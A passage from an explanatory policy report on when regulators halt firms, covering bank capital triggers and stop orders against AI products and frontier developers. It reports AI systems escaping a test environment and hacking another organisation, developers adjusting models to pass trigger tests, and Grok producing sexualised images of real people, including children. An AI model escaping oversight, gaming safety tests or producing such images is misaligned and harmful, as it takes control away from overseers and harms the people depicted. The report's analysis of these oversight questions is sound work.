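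If the same holds outside banking, a regulator will find it hardest to act when a danger is most widespread, because it would have to stop so many firms. In 1979 the NRC ordered five reactors to shut over one arithmetic error and did not hesitate because of the number, but those five supplied only a small part of the country's power.

The most direct evidence about economic pressure comes from the ratings American examiners give banks, from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks as they took turns examining them from 1996 to 2010. Because the schedule fixed who came next, federal examiners had no reason to arrive more often when a bank was doing badly.

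Federal examiners made 62 per cent of the downgrades, and state examiners made the rest. State examiners also made 55 per cent of the upgrades, partly reversing federal downgrades. The average rating rose and fell as the two took turns examining banks.

Where federal examiners had rated a bank more severely than the state had, that bank was more likely to get into serious trouble later, which suggests that the difference didn't arise simply because federal examiners were too harsh. A gap one standard deviation wider was associated with a 40 per cent higher likelihood of such trouble. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures, and the FDIC sold failed banks' assets there at larger discounts. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't prove that leniency caused the failures.

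Local unemployment had a larger effect on state examiners' leniency than any other factor tested. Examiners were most lenient when the local economy was weak, which is also when careful examination matters most. Shortages of money and skilled staff also contributed. The study found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the theory that examiners go easy on banks that might later hire them. State officials seem to have been protecting local jobs and credit, and officials at a nuclear or aviation regulator could feel the same concern without any improper ties to the firms they regulate.

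These are effects on ratings, and a lenient rating does not always delay a closure. But the experiment from the 2008 crisis used the same rotation and found that banks under stricter examiners closed sooner.

### Prompt corrective action

By 1991 Congress was looking for a way to make bank regulators act. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half the cases, supervision had neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the cause of the problem. The federal regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with banks. In testimony the same year, GAO said the regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of the 72 cases. It proposed a "tripwire system" that would require forceful action when a bank met specified conditions.

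Congress enacted a version of this idea that December, in section 38 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act (12 U.S.C. 1831o). The system, called prompt corrective action, sets fixed triggers in law that oblige the regulator to act. Supervisors use several measures of capital, some of which give more weight to risky assets. The table shows the simplest, the ratio of capital to total assets.

| Category | Capital as a share of assets | What the law requires |
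|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | The bank may not pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | The same limit on dividends |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to rebuild its capital, usually within 45 days, limit its growth, and get permission before it opens branches or buys other companies |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The supervisor must also impose at least one stronger measure, such as making the bank issue shares, merge or replace its managers |
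| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a stricter definition of capital | The supervisor must place the bank under outside control within 90 days, normally by closing it |

The 90-day limit has exceptions. The supervisor may take a different action if the FDIC agrees and the supervisor documents why it would work better. That permission lapses after 90 days unless the supervisor justifies it again. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average during the quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category, the supervisor must close it. Even then, a bank can stay open if it is solvent and improving and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable.

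The system reverses the usual burden of justification. A supervisor can close a bank at the 2 per cent threshold without further argument, but to delay must write down a reason and get another agency to accept it. That permission lapses, so the delay cannot continue by default. The system also protects officials from blame for a closure, because they are following a rule that Congress wrote.

### Triggers that came too late

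The financial crisis was the first severe test of prompt corrective action. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reports that more than 300 insured banks and thrifts failed between 2007 and mid-2011, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion. American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels* summarised GAO as finding that the system did little to save troubled banks or contain their cost because capital lags behind other signs of a bank's health.

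Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a review by the central bank's inspector general, found that regulators had applied the rules appropriately. It attributed the problems to the rules' reliance on capital and the suddenness of the downturn.

Correia and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 faced prompt corrective action beforehand. Most became critically undercapitalised only just before they failed, so supervisors had no time to use the earlier steps. Yet supervisors knew about the danger. In the year before failure, 70 per cent of failing banks had the worst rating, 5, and more than 80 per cent had received some public enforcement action before they failed.

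The delay arises because a bank can be insolvent long before its accounts show it. Suppose the bank in the earlier example, which owes $20 million more than it owns, still shows assets of $1,000 million and capital of $60 million, or 6 per cent, because it has not yet reported $80 million of loan losses. It reports $10 million of these losses each quarter and otherwise breaks even. After nine months it is undercapitalised and must write a plan. After a year its reported capital is $20 million on assets of $960 million, still just above 2 per cent. It becomes critically undercapitalised in the fifth quarter, and the supervisor then has another 90 days. An insolvent bank can therefore stay open for about 18 months, long enough for several gambles, without anybody breaking the closure rule.

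An examiner who made the bank report the whole $80 million at once would trip the last trigger that day. Examiners have this power, and it has a large effect on reported capital. In the five years before failure, a typical failing bank's reported capital fell by about 9 percentage points, and around 4 of those came from corrections to accounts it had already filed. After an examination in its last year, a failing bank had a 30 per cent chance of revising its capital downward and only a 2 or 3 per cent chance of revising it upward.

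The fixed trigger therefore left supervisors with much of their discretion. They no longer had to decide whether a bank with 2 per cent capital should close, but they still influenced how soon a bank's accounts showed capital that low. A supervisor who worries about local jobs can accept a generous valuation of a property loan, and the law will then not require a closure until much later. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks reported more bad loans when federal examiners were in charge, and that some of the adjustment began in the two quarters before those examiners arrived, evidently because the banks knew they would be harder to satisfy.

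Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without reaching the first of these triggers. It had invested its customers' deposits in long-term bonds, which lost market value when interest rates rose. Accounting rules let a bank value bonds it means to keep at roughly what it paid for them, so much of the loss never reduced Silicon Valley Bank's official capital. The bank therefore still counted as well capitalised. On 9 March depositors withdrew about $42 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank the next day. Even a trigger based on accurate capital figures would have had to take effect months earlier, because a 90-day limit is too slow to deal with a run that lasts a day.

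Supervisors had rated the bank 2, or satisfactory, and were criticised for not understanding its risks. The Federal Reserve's own review that April concluded that they had also been too slow to make the bank correct the weaknesses they did find. Supervisors rarely rate a failing bank so well; only 7 per cent of failing banks had a rating of 1 or 2 in their last year. But the ratings predict failures caused by bad loans, which develop over years, much better than failures caused by a sudden run.

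### Choosing what to measure

An obvious remedy is a better measure. In *Fixing prompt corrective action*, Kupiec (2016) proposed using the nonperforming asset coverage ratio as an early warning because it takes account of loans that borrowers have stopped repaying. Banks have less freedom to disguise these loans than to delay admitting a loss. Consistent with this, when failing banks corrected their figures for these loans after an examination, they revised them up about as often as down, whereas they nearly always revised capital down. Banks can still manipulate the measure to some extent, as the adjustments before federal examinations show.

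If Congress had instead required closure whenever supervisors gave a bank a 5, the worst rating, the rule would have closed many banks that could have survived. Supervisors' ratings predict failure well, but only about 30 per cent of banks rated 5 failed within the next three years, though some of the others may have survived because supervisors intervened. Automatic closure would also have given lenient examiners a new reason to rate a bank 4 when it deserved a 5.

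The capital trigger has the opposite problem. Almost no bank that survived ever faced prompt corrective action, but for most failing banks it came too late. An earlier trigger would catch more failing banks in time but would also raise more false alarms. Regulators can tolerate those false alarms in a graduated system, where an early trigger requires only a mild step, such as an inspection or a halt to dividends, and closure requires stronger evidence.

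Even a late trigger may be better than none. It ends forbearance that might otherwise continue for years, as it did with the thrifts, and it makes exceptions visible because somebody has to sign them. But a regulator may wrongly treat a bank above the trigger level as safe, or believe that it has no authority to act until the bank falls below that level. Section 38 does not forbid earlier action, but GAO had already found in 1991 that supervisors concentrated on capital and neglected the problems that were depleting it.

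### Reactors, aircraft and software

The finding that examiners go easy on banks when local unemployment is high is probably the part of this evidence that applies best to other regulators, because any regulator can feel that pressure. The size of the effects may not carry over. Closing a bank late mostly costs an insurance fund money, but grounding aircraft late can kill people, and fear of being blamed for deaths should make officials less willing to wait.

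Closing a bank also costs less than shutting down a reactor. In more than 500 of the 557 bank closures since 2000, another bank bought the failed one, usually taking over all its deposits, so customers could go on using their accounts. Selling a cracked reactor to another company over a weekend would not get it running by Monday. The Peach Bottom nuclear plant stayed shut for more than two years, so a false alarm from an automatic trigger would be far more expensive for a reactor than for a bank.

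The measurement is the hardest part to copy. Capital is an imperfect measure, but every bank reports it each quarter, and it relates directly to what the insurer stands to lose. Davis-Besse's licence contained a fixed trigger, the discovery of a leak, but that gave the owner a reason not to look for leaks. A trigger based on the FAA's forecast of 737 MAX crashes would have relied on a guess about how many crews would recover.

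The triggers proposed for AI models face two difficulties. A typical failing bank weakens over about five years, which leaves time to intervene in several steps, but a single update can make a model dangerous overnight. A developer who knows which test sets off the trigger can also adjust the model to pass it, much as banks tidied their accounts before a federal examination.

When nobody can measure the danger reliably, a law can tie the trigger to something easier to check, such as whether the owner has done an inspection by a set date. The NRC tried this with its inspection deadline in 2001, but it had chosen the date itself and struggled to defend it. The 2 per cent line for banks is just as arbitrary, but bank supervisors don't have to defend it because Congress made it law before anyone knew which banks it would close.

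## Summary orders against AI products since 2023

AI products have no measure comparable to a bank's capital ratio, so the regulators who have stopped one since 2023 had to judge each case individually. They used laws on data protection, road safety and online content, and mostly acted within days or weeks. Most of the firms were foreign, and stopping their products cost the regulator's own country little. The main exception is Cruise, a Californian robotaxi company.

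### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, showed users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the fault could also have exposed names, e-mail addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

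The leak prompted the inquiry, but the order rested on wider complaints. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) sets these out. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for training its models on it. ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about people. The service was meant for users over 13, but OpenAI did not check users' ages. These problems had existed since OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but the Garante acted four months later, ten days after the leak. At Peach Bottom, too, a single event led the regulator to act on a problem that had gone on for months.

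The order covered only data processing, but OpenAI couldn't run a chatbot for Italians without processing what they typed. It therefore blocked access from Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The company had 20 days to answer the Garante but took the service offline before replying. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review*, 2023).

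OpenAI asked the Garante to lift the order, and the two sides met by video on 5 April. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven by 30 April, before the service could return. Among other things, it had to:

- publish an explanation of how it used personal data to train its models;
- let people object to that use;
- let people correct false information about themselves, or delete it if correction was technically impossible;
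- ask users their age.

OpenAI also had to run a public information campaign by 15 May and submit a plan for proper age checks by 31 May. The stop lasted 29 days. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023).

Some of the remedies were modest. New users only had to type in a date of birth, and OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct false information. But OpenAI had to make most of its changes before it could switch ChatGPT back on, which was better than at Davis-Besse, where the reactor kept running on the basis of promises.

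Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, called the Garante's order disproportionate. The lawyer Carlo Blengino, in a message that Benedetto (2023) quoted on a mailing list, objected that the president had signed it alone and had given no reasons for such extraordinary urgency. The Garante's rules allow its president to act alone when there is no time to convene the board, but the measure lapses unless the board ratifies it within 30 days. The board ratified the order on 8 April. The Garante also said publicly that it did not intend to hold back AI development.

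The ratification addresses the objection that only one person signed the order, but not whether the order was urgent. OpenAI had already repaired the leak, and the other problems were four months old, so taking a week to hear the company first would have done little extra harm. The best defence of the order is that it was easy to reverse. OpenAI could restart ChatGPT in Italy within hours, and in the earlier reactor example, stopping immediately made sense when the cost built up day by day.

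Italian users bore much of that daily cost, although it is hard to measure. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days. Their later, larger study found that experienced programmers did worse on routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code.

### A fine that did not survive

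The Garante's ordinary proceeding took much longer. On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the leak to the Garante, had not identified a legal basis before it began training, had informed people inadequately and had no system for checking ages. OpenAI had also broken one of the April 2023 conditions by running its earlier information campaign, through newspaper advertisements and an interview, without agreeing the content with the Garante.

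A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The court considered only whether the Garante had been the right authority to decide the case (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company with a base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante had formally opened its case. The judge held that the Garante should then have sent the case to Ireland.

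The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. The judge replied that a court would then have to examine the violations before deciding who had the power to punish them. The court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed out (PPC Land, *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, 2026).

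An article by the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) questioned why the fine was almost as large as the €20 million penalty against Clearview AI, a company known for mass facial recognition. However, it described the violations themselves as difficult to contest.

By the court's reasoning, the fine failed because it came too late. If the Garante had reached a final decision before 15 February 2024, the Irish subsidiary would not have affected its jurisdiction. The case did not cover the emergency order of 2023, whereas at Biblis the courts ruled against the immediate order itself. The Rome judge noted that the GDPR lets any national authority take provisional measures when it must act urgently to protect people's rights. A company with a base in Ireland can therefore still face an immediate stop in Italy, though for three months at most.

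### DeepSeek

The Garante moved faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that people had downloaded millions of times within days (Garante, 2026). On 28 January 2025 it asked the two companies behind the service what data they collected and where they kept it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this completely unsatisfactory and on 30 January (Chiara, 2025) ordered them to stop processing Italians' data.

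The Garante acted although no leak had occurred, because the companies would not supply the information it needed to judge the danger. NRC staff reasoned the same way about FirstEnergy's missing inspections until the last week of November 2001. But an order of this kind depends on the company's cooperation. OpenAI itself blocked users in Italy, whereas DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any authority over it.

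### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped briefly. It then drove about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour, with her trapped underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why, and filed the results with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). The car's software had wrongly concluded that the collision was from the side, and it was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side collision but make an emergency stop after a frontal one. Exponent thought a careful human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

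By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. That day Cruise briefed the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, without mentioning the dragging. Cruise's staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video over a poor internet connection and waited for questions. The DMV's officials left without realising that the car had moved again. San Francisco officials saw the same video that afternoon over a working connection, noticed the second movement and asked about it.

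On 10 October the DMV asked for longer footage from nine cameras by the following day. Cruise waited until 13 October, then showed a six-camera version without the lower front views, which had captured the dragging most clearly. When DMV officials objected, Cruise uploaded the 45-second video. Three days later the officials accused the company of misleading them. The DMV said it had learned of the car's second movement only from another government agency.

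Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), blamed poor leadership and found no evidence that employees had meant to deceive regulators. It pointed out that Cruise had sent the video to the federal road safety agency on 3 October, which would make little sense if Cruise were trying to hide it. But the firm also heard second-hand accounts that an employee was relieved the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging. Smith (2024), a legal scholar who studies automated driving, observed that the firm's clients included GM and that its report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false accident report with the road safety agency, and agreed to pay $500,000.

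The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the accident and 11 days after it received the video. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds, including that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Under one of the rules cited, the department "shall" suspend a testing permit immediately if public safety requires it. The NRC's and FAA's provisions use "may", so California's rule leaves less room for forbearance. But an official must still decide what safety requires, so the rule is not a fixed trigger like the 2 per cent line for banks.

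That morning Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had asked the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, for another solution on a call. By his own account, Vogt asked whether this was "what we want to do for the industry" after an accident that a human had caused. Gordon said he would consider a delay, but the order came out at 10:28 a.m. Economic appeals to regulators are rarely recorded this clearly, and this one failed. Gordon had told Cruise that he kept his distance from the investigation, which may have made it easier for his staff to resist pressure on him.

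The suspension was also easy to defend locally. In August the DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine, and the company had agreed. San Francisco had wanted stricter safety requirements before any expansion, and its city attorney applauded the suspension (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). Passengers could take a taxi or a bus, so nearly all the cost fell on Cruise and GM.

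### What the suspension did to Cruise

Cruise could still test its cars in California with a human behind the wheel. Within days it stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to change the software. Vogt and his co-founder Daniel Kan resigned that month, and in December the company laid off about 900 people, a quarter of its staff. It never restarted its robotaxi service in California.

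In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the time and resources it would need, and described the decision as a change of strategy (GM, 2024). Cruise had by then lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million (Michigan Public, 2024). The suspension can't explain losses of that size, but it did damage a company that depended on GM's willingness to keep funding it, and GM cut its spending on Cruise after the accident.

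SiliconANGLE (2024) argued that one accident should not have been enough to suspend Cruise's operations, although it thought the accident had exposed deeper problems. Cruise's recall filing gives some support for leniency. Cruise estimated in the filing that the old software might cause a similar serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving a million miles a month would take between ten months and eight years to cover that distance. If the DMV had trusted those figures, it could have let the cars run for the few weeks that a software update needed.

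But Cruise published the estimate only after the suspension, and by October the DMV had good reason to doubt anything the company told it. Stello's order at Peach Bottom had rested on a similar loss of confidence. One accident was also better evidence about Cruise's cars than it would have been about a human driver, because every car in the fleet ran similar software. The DMV answered Vogt's point about the human driver in its order, which concerned what the robotaxi did after the first impact and what Cruise failed to disclose.

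### Tesla's suspended suspension

The same department treated Tesla very differently. In July 2022 the DMV formally accused the carmaker of misleading customers by advertising driver assistance systems as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", although a human had to supervise both. An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025 and recommended suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days.

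On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's findings but postponed the manufacturing suspension indefinitely and gave Tesla 60 days to change its advertising before the sales suspension would begin. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its marketing in California and would keep its licence. Tesla had complained that no customer had come forward to report a problem, and it went to court that month to overturn the finding against it.

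The DMV brought its case against Tesla as an ordinary disciplinary proceeding, in which the firm gets a hearing first, rather than issuing a summary shutdown order. The charge concerned wording that Tesla could change without stopping any cars, and it is normal to hold back a penalty while a firm corrects an advertisement. Still, a manufacturing suspension would have closed Tesla's factory in Fremont, which has thousands of workers, for a month. That would have cost California far more than removing Cruise's robotaxis, and a regulator worried about the cost would probably have chosen the same compromise. The outcome is therefore consistent with economic pressure, but it doesn't show that economic pressure caused it.

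### Grok: blocks in some countries, investigations in others

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok complied, and some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Elon Musk's American company xAI develops Grok and owns X.

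Governments reacted within the same few weeks but in different ways:

- **2 January:** India gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about the images.
- **10 and 11 January:** Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok. The Philippines followed a few days later.
- **12 January:** Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation, a week after it had first contacted X.
- **14 January:** California's attorney general announced an investigation, and two days later demanded that xAI stop producing the images.
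- **26 January:** The European Commission opened an investigation under the EU's law on online platforms. It had ordered X on 8 January to preserve relevant documents.

X restricted image generation to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The first blocks, Ofcom's investigation and the public outrage all came before this second change, so it is unclear which of them caused it. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised further safeguards.

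Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. Malaysia's regulator defended its block by saying that it had sent X two notices, on 3 and 8 January, and that in its replies the company relied mainly on users to report harmful images. The company had therefore had a brief chance to respond. A block also stops every harmless use of a chatbot, which is a real drawback, but this one was temporary and the regulator had stated the conditions for lifting it.

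The slower authorities had weaker or more cumbersome powers. Ofcom must ask a court to block a service. The Commission could have ordered interim measures, but X had already announced its restrictions by the time the Commission opened its case. American officials had also warned Britain against banning X. Fear of retaliation may have encouraged caution, though the legal procedure alone would explain Ofcom's choice.

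### Speed, nationality and cost

| Case | Time from evidence to action | The firm | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 10 days from the leak, four months from launch | American | OpenAI and Italian users, for 29 days |
| DeepSeek, Italy | 2 days from the Garante's questions | Chinese | DeepSeek and its Italian users |
| Cruise, California | 22 days from the accident, 11 from receipt of the video | Local | Cruise and GM |
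| Tesla, California | Over three years from the accusation, with no suspension | American, with a large local factory | Tesla, mainly in legal fees and new advertising |
| Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia | About 10 days | American | xAI and local users, for 12 to 22 days |
| Grok, Britain and the EU | About 10 and 24 days, to open investigations | American | People in the altered pictures, until X acted |

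The fastest orders were all against foreign companies. That fits the idea that regulators hesitate to harm domestic industry, but it also has a simpler explanation. Nearly all the leading chatbots are American or Chinese, so most of the world's regulators can only act against foreign ones. The Cruise case shows that a regulator can stop a local company quickly when it has hard evidence, distrusts the company and expects little public inconvenience. All three were true of the DMV in October 2023 and of the NRC at Peach Bottom.

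These cases also provide little evidence about orders that regulators decided not to issue, because a quiet decision not to act against a chatbot leaves no public record. Apart from Cruise, no company in the table faced a stop that threatened its whole business. OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI temporarily lost users in a few countries but could train new models throughout.

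## Powers to stop frontier AI development, and the pressures on their use

Orders like those against ChatGPT and Grok take a product away from users. An official would need a different power to stop a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) from building its next model. As of December 2026, no statute in the United States, the European Union or Britain clearly grants that power. The EU can force a model off its market, and the US government has used laws written for other purposes to restrict models. The pauses that followed the safety incidents of 2026 were the developers' own decisions.

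### The EU can withdraw a model

The closest thing to a summary shutdown order is in the EU's AI Act. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request a company to restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". A company that refuses risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

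The Commission's AI Office can also examine a model before deciding. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The NRC didn't have this option at Davis-Besse because nobody could inspect the nozzles while the reactor ran.

Under the Act, regulators can hear from a company before acting, but they can also move quickly. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. If the company offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter. Such commitments resemble FirstEnergy's compensatory measures, except that the Commission could fine a company for breaking its promises. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) also gives developers the procedural rights in an older EU regulation on product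 safety. Those rights normally include at least ten working days to respond, but an authority can act before then if the matter is too urgent to wait.

Article 93 has applied only since 2 August 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. No public evidence shows that the Commission has used the power. The article also concerns what a company sells, so a developer could obey an order to withdraw a model from Europe and keep training the next one in California.

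### American states require reports

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

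None of the three creates a summary shutdown order. If a model broke out of a test and its developer reported this on time, the developer would have complied with the law, and the report would not authorize any official to stop the next test. The penalties are also small. New York's framework and reporting duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so even the smallest of them takes in $1 million in less than a day.

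The laws could still make a stop more likely by giving officials evidence. The Peach Bottom order began with an insider's tip, and whistleblower protection makes such tips less risky for employees.

### Washington's improvised powers

The US government has already forced one developer to withdraw its best models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Gold's *'It feels like early COVID'* reports that the Commerce Department then issued an export control ban that made the company pull both Mythos and its public version, Fable. Officials worried that users could bypass the models' safeguards. The White House also wanted OpenAI to restrict its best model to partners that officials had approved.

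This is good evidence against the idea that officials always give in to economic pressure, because they restricted two American companies that are central to the country's rivalry with China. But the restrictions didn't last. Anthropic called the government's actions overblown, OpenAI objected that the approach was unsustainable, and both companies later released the models widely. Gold reports only that the parties resolved their disputes, so it is unclear whether better safeguards or the cost of the restrictions changed officials' minds. The ban also covered only access to finished models, so Anthropic could keep training new ones.

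Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether any existing federal law covers AI training. AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the government could already require American companies to slow down. A reader commented that no statute mentions training runs and that the two most likely candidates are poorly suited to the purpose. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president wide powers over commerce in an emergency, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that it does not authorise peacetime tariffs. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct industrial production, but Congress designed it to increase factory output, and using it to restrict data centres would be new.

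The same reader estimated that a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule, partly because agencies spend one or two years collecting and answering public comments. Another reader noted that Congress passed emergency laws within days after the 11 September 2001 attacks and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The estimate of four to six years is probably too pessimistic for a real emergency, since federal law lets an agency skip public comment when it has good cause. Neither reader is a legal authority, but Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* also concluded in 2023 that no American agency had clear authority to halt training. It predicted an immediate court challenge to any halt, perhaps on the ground that the First Amendment protects a company's right to train on lawfully obtained data.

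That uncertainty matters even if a court would eventually side with the government. Some NRC officials were reluctant to go to court over Davis-Besse without "a guaranteed win", even though they had a rule that plainly covered the plant. An official relying on a 1950s production law to stop a training run would have much more reason to hesitate.

In another dispute, the government used a drastic power against Anthropic for almost the opposite reason. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In August a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that a federal appeals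 court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one in September. Anthropic's economic importance did not protect it. But the case is little evidence of whether officials would accept the same cost for the sake of safety, because they were punishing Anthropic for keeping restrictions on its models.

### Britain's last-resort clause

British legislators have proposed the most direct power. By early June 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had put forward an amendment to a cyber security bill that would have let ministers acquire "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them. The amendment had 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independents, according to UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026). Hansard's record of the debate, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)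 Bill* (2026), lists it among the clauses before the House of Commons on 16 June. The Commons passed the Bill without the amendment, and held no vote on the Bill as a whole, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records.

In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed a revised version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Before ordering a shutdown, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

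- there is a security or operational compromise of a network or information system covered by the Bill, such as those of essential services;
- an AI system caused or contributed to it;
- the compromise is reasonably likely to cause or contribute to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

"Reasonable grounds" is a fairly low standard of proof, like the "adequate evidence" the NRC needs. But the clause applies only once a system has been compromised, so the minister could not act on alarming laboratory test results alone. The clause would have covered OpenAI's escaped test system, described below, only if it had broken into a system the Bill covers and threatened a catastrophe there.

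The clause covers what happens before and after a stop in more detail. Data centres and AI companies would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, hold regular emergency exercises, and report on the incident and prevent a recurrence before restarting. Executives who ignored these duties could face up to two years in prison if they were personally the operator or provider, while companies would face fines. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. A court reviewing the enforcement measures could cancel them and award compensation. Compensation is fair to a company wrongly shut down, but after RWE's €235 million claim over Biblis, the risk of having to pay it might also make a minister delay an order.

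Lord Clement-Jones called the proposed kill switch power a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected it on 11 September. The Cabinet Office replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). The main reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's summary of the BBC's report, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

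The government is right that a British minister can't stop training in California. That objection is weaker in the emergency the clause describes, because shutting a British data centre would stop an attack that an AI system was running from it. An order in one country can also change a product elsewhere, as happened when OpenAI altered ChatGPT to satisfy Italy.

*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) says that a week earlier ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. On 19 October they proposed their own amendment, intended to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. Later regulations would set out the details, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

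Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that this clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. She also complained that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine the clause. Officials can't stop a model with an inspection power, but they could use it to avoid relying on the company's own information, as the NRC had to rely on the owner's at Davis-Besse.

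### The companies stopped themselves

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an advanced system of several AI agents had escaped from its test environment and hacked into another organisation's computers. Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar incidents. Gold reported that OpenAI would stop training its models for several weeks while it made internal changes. No public evidence shows that a regulator ordered the halt.

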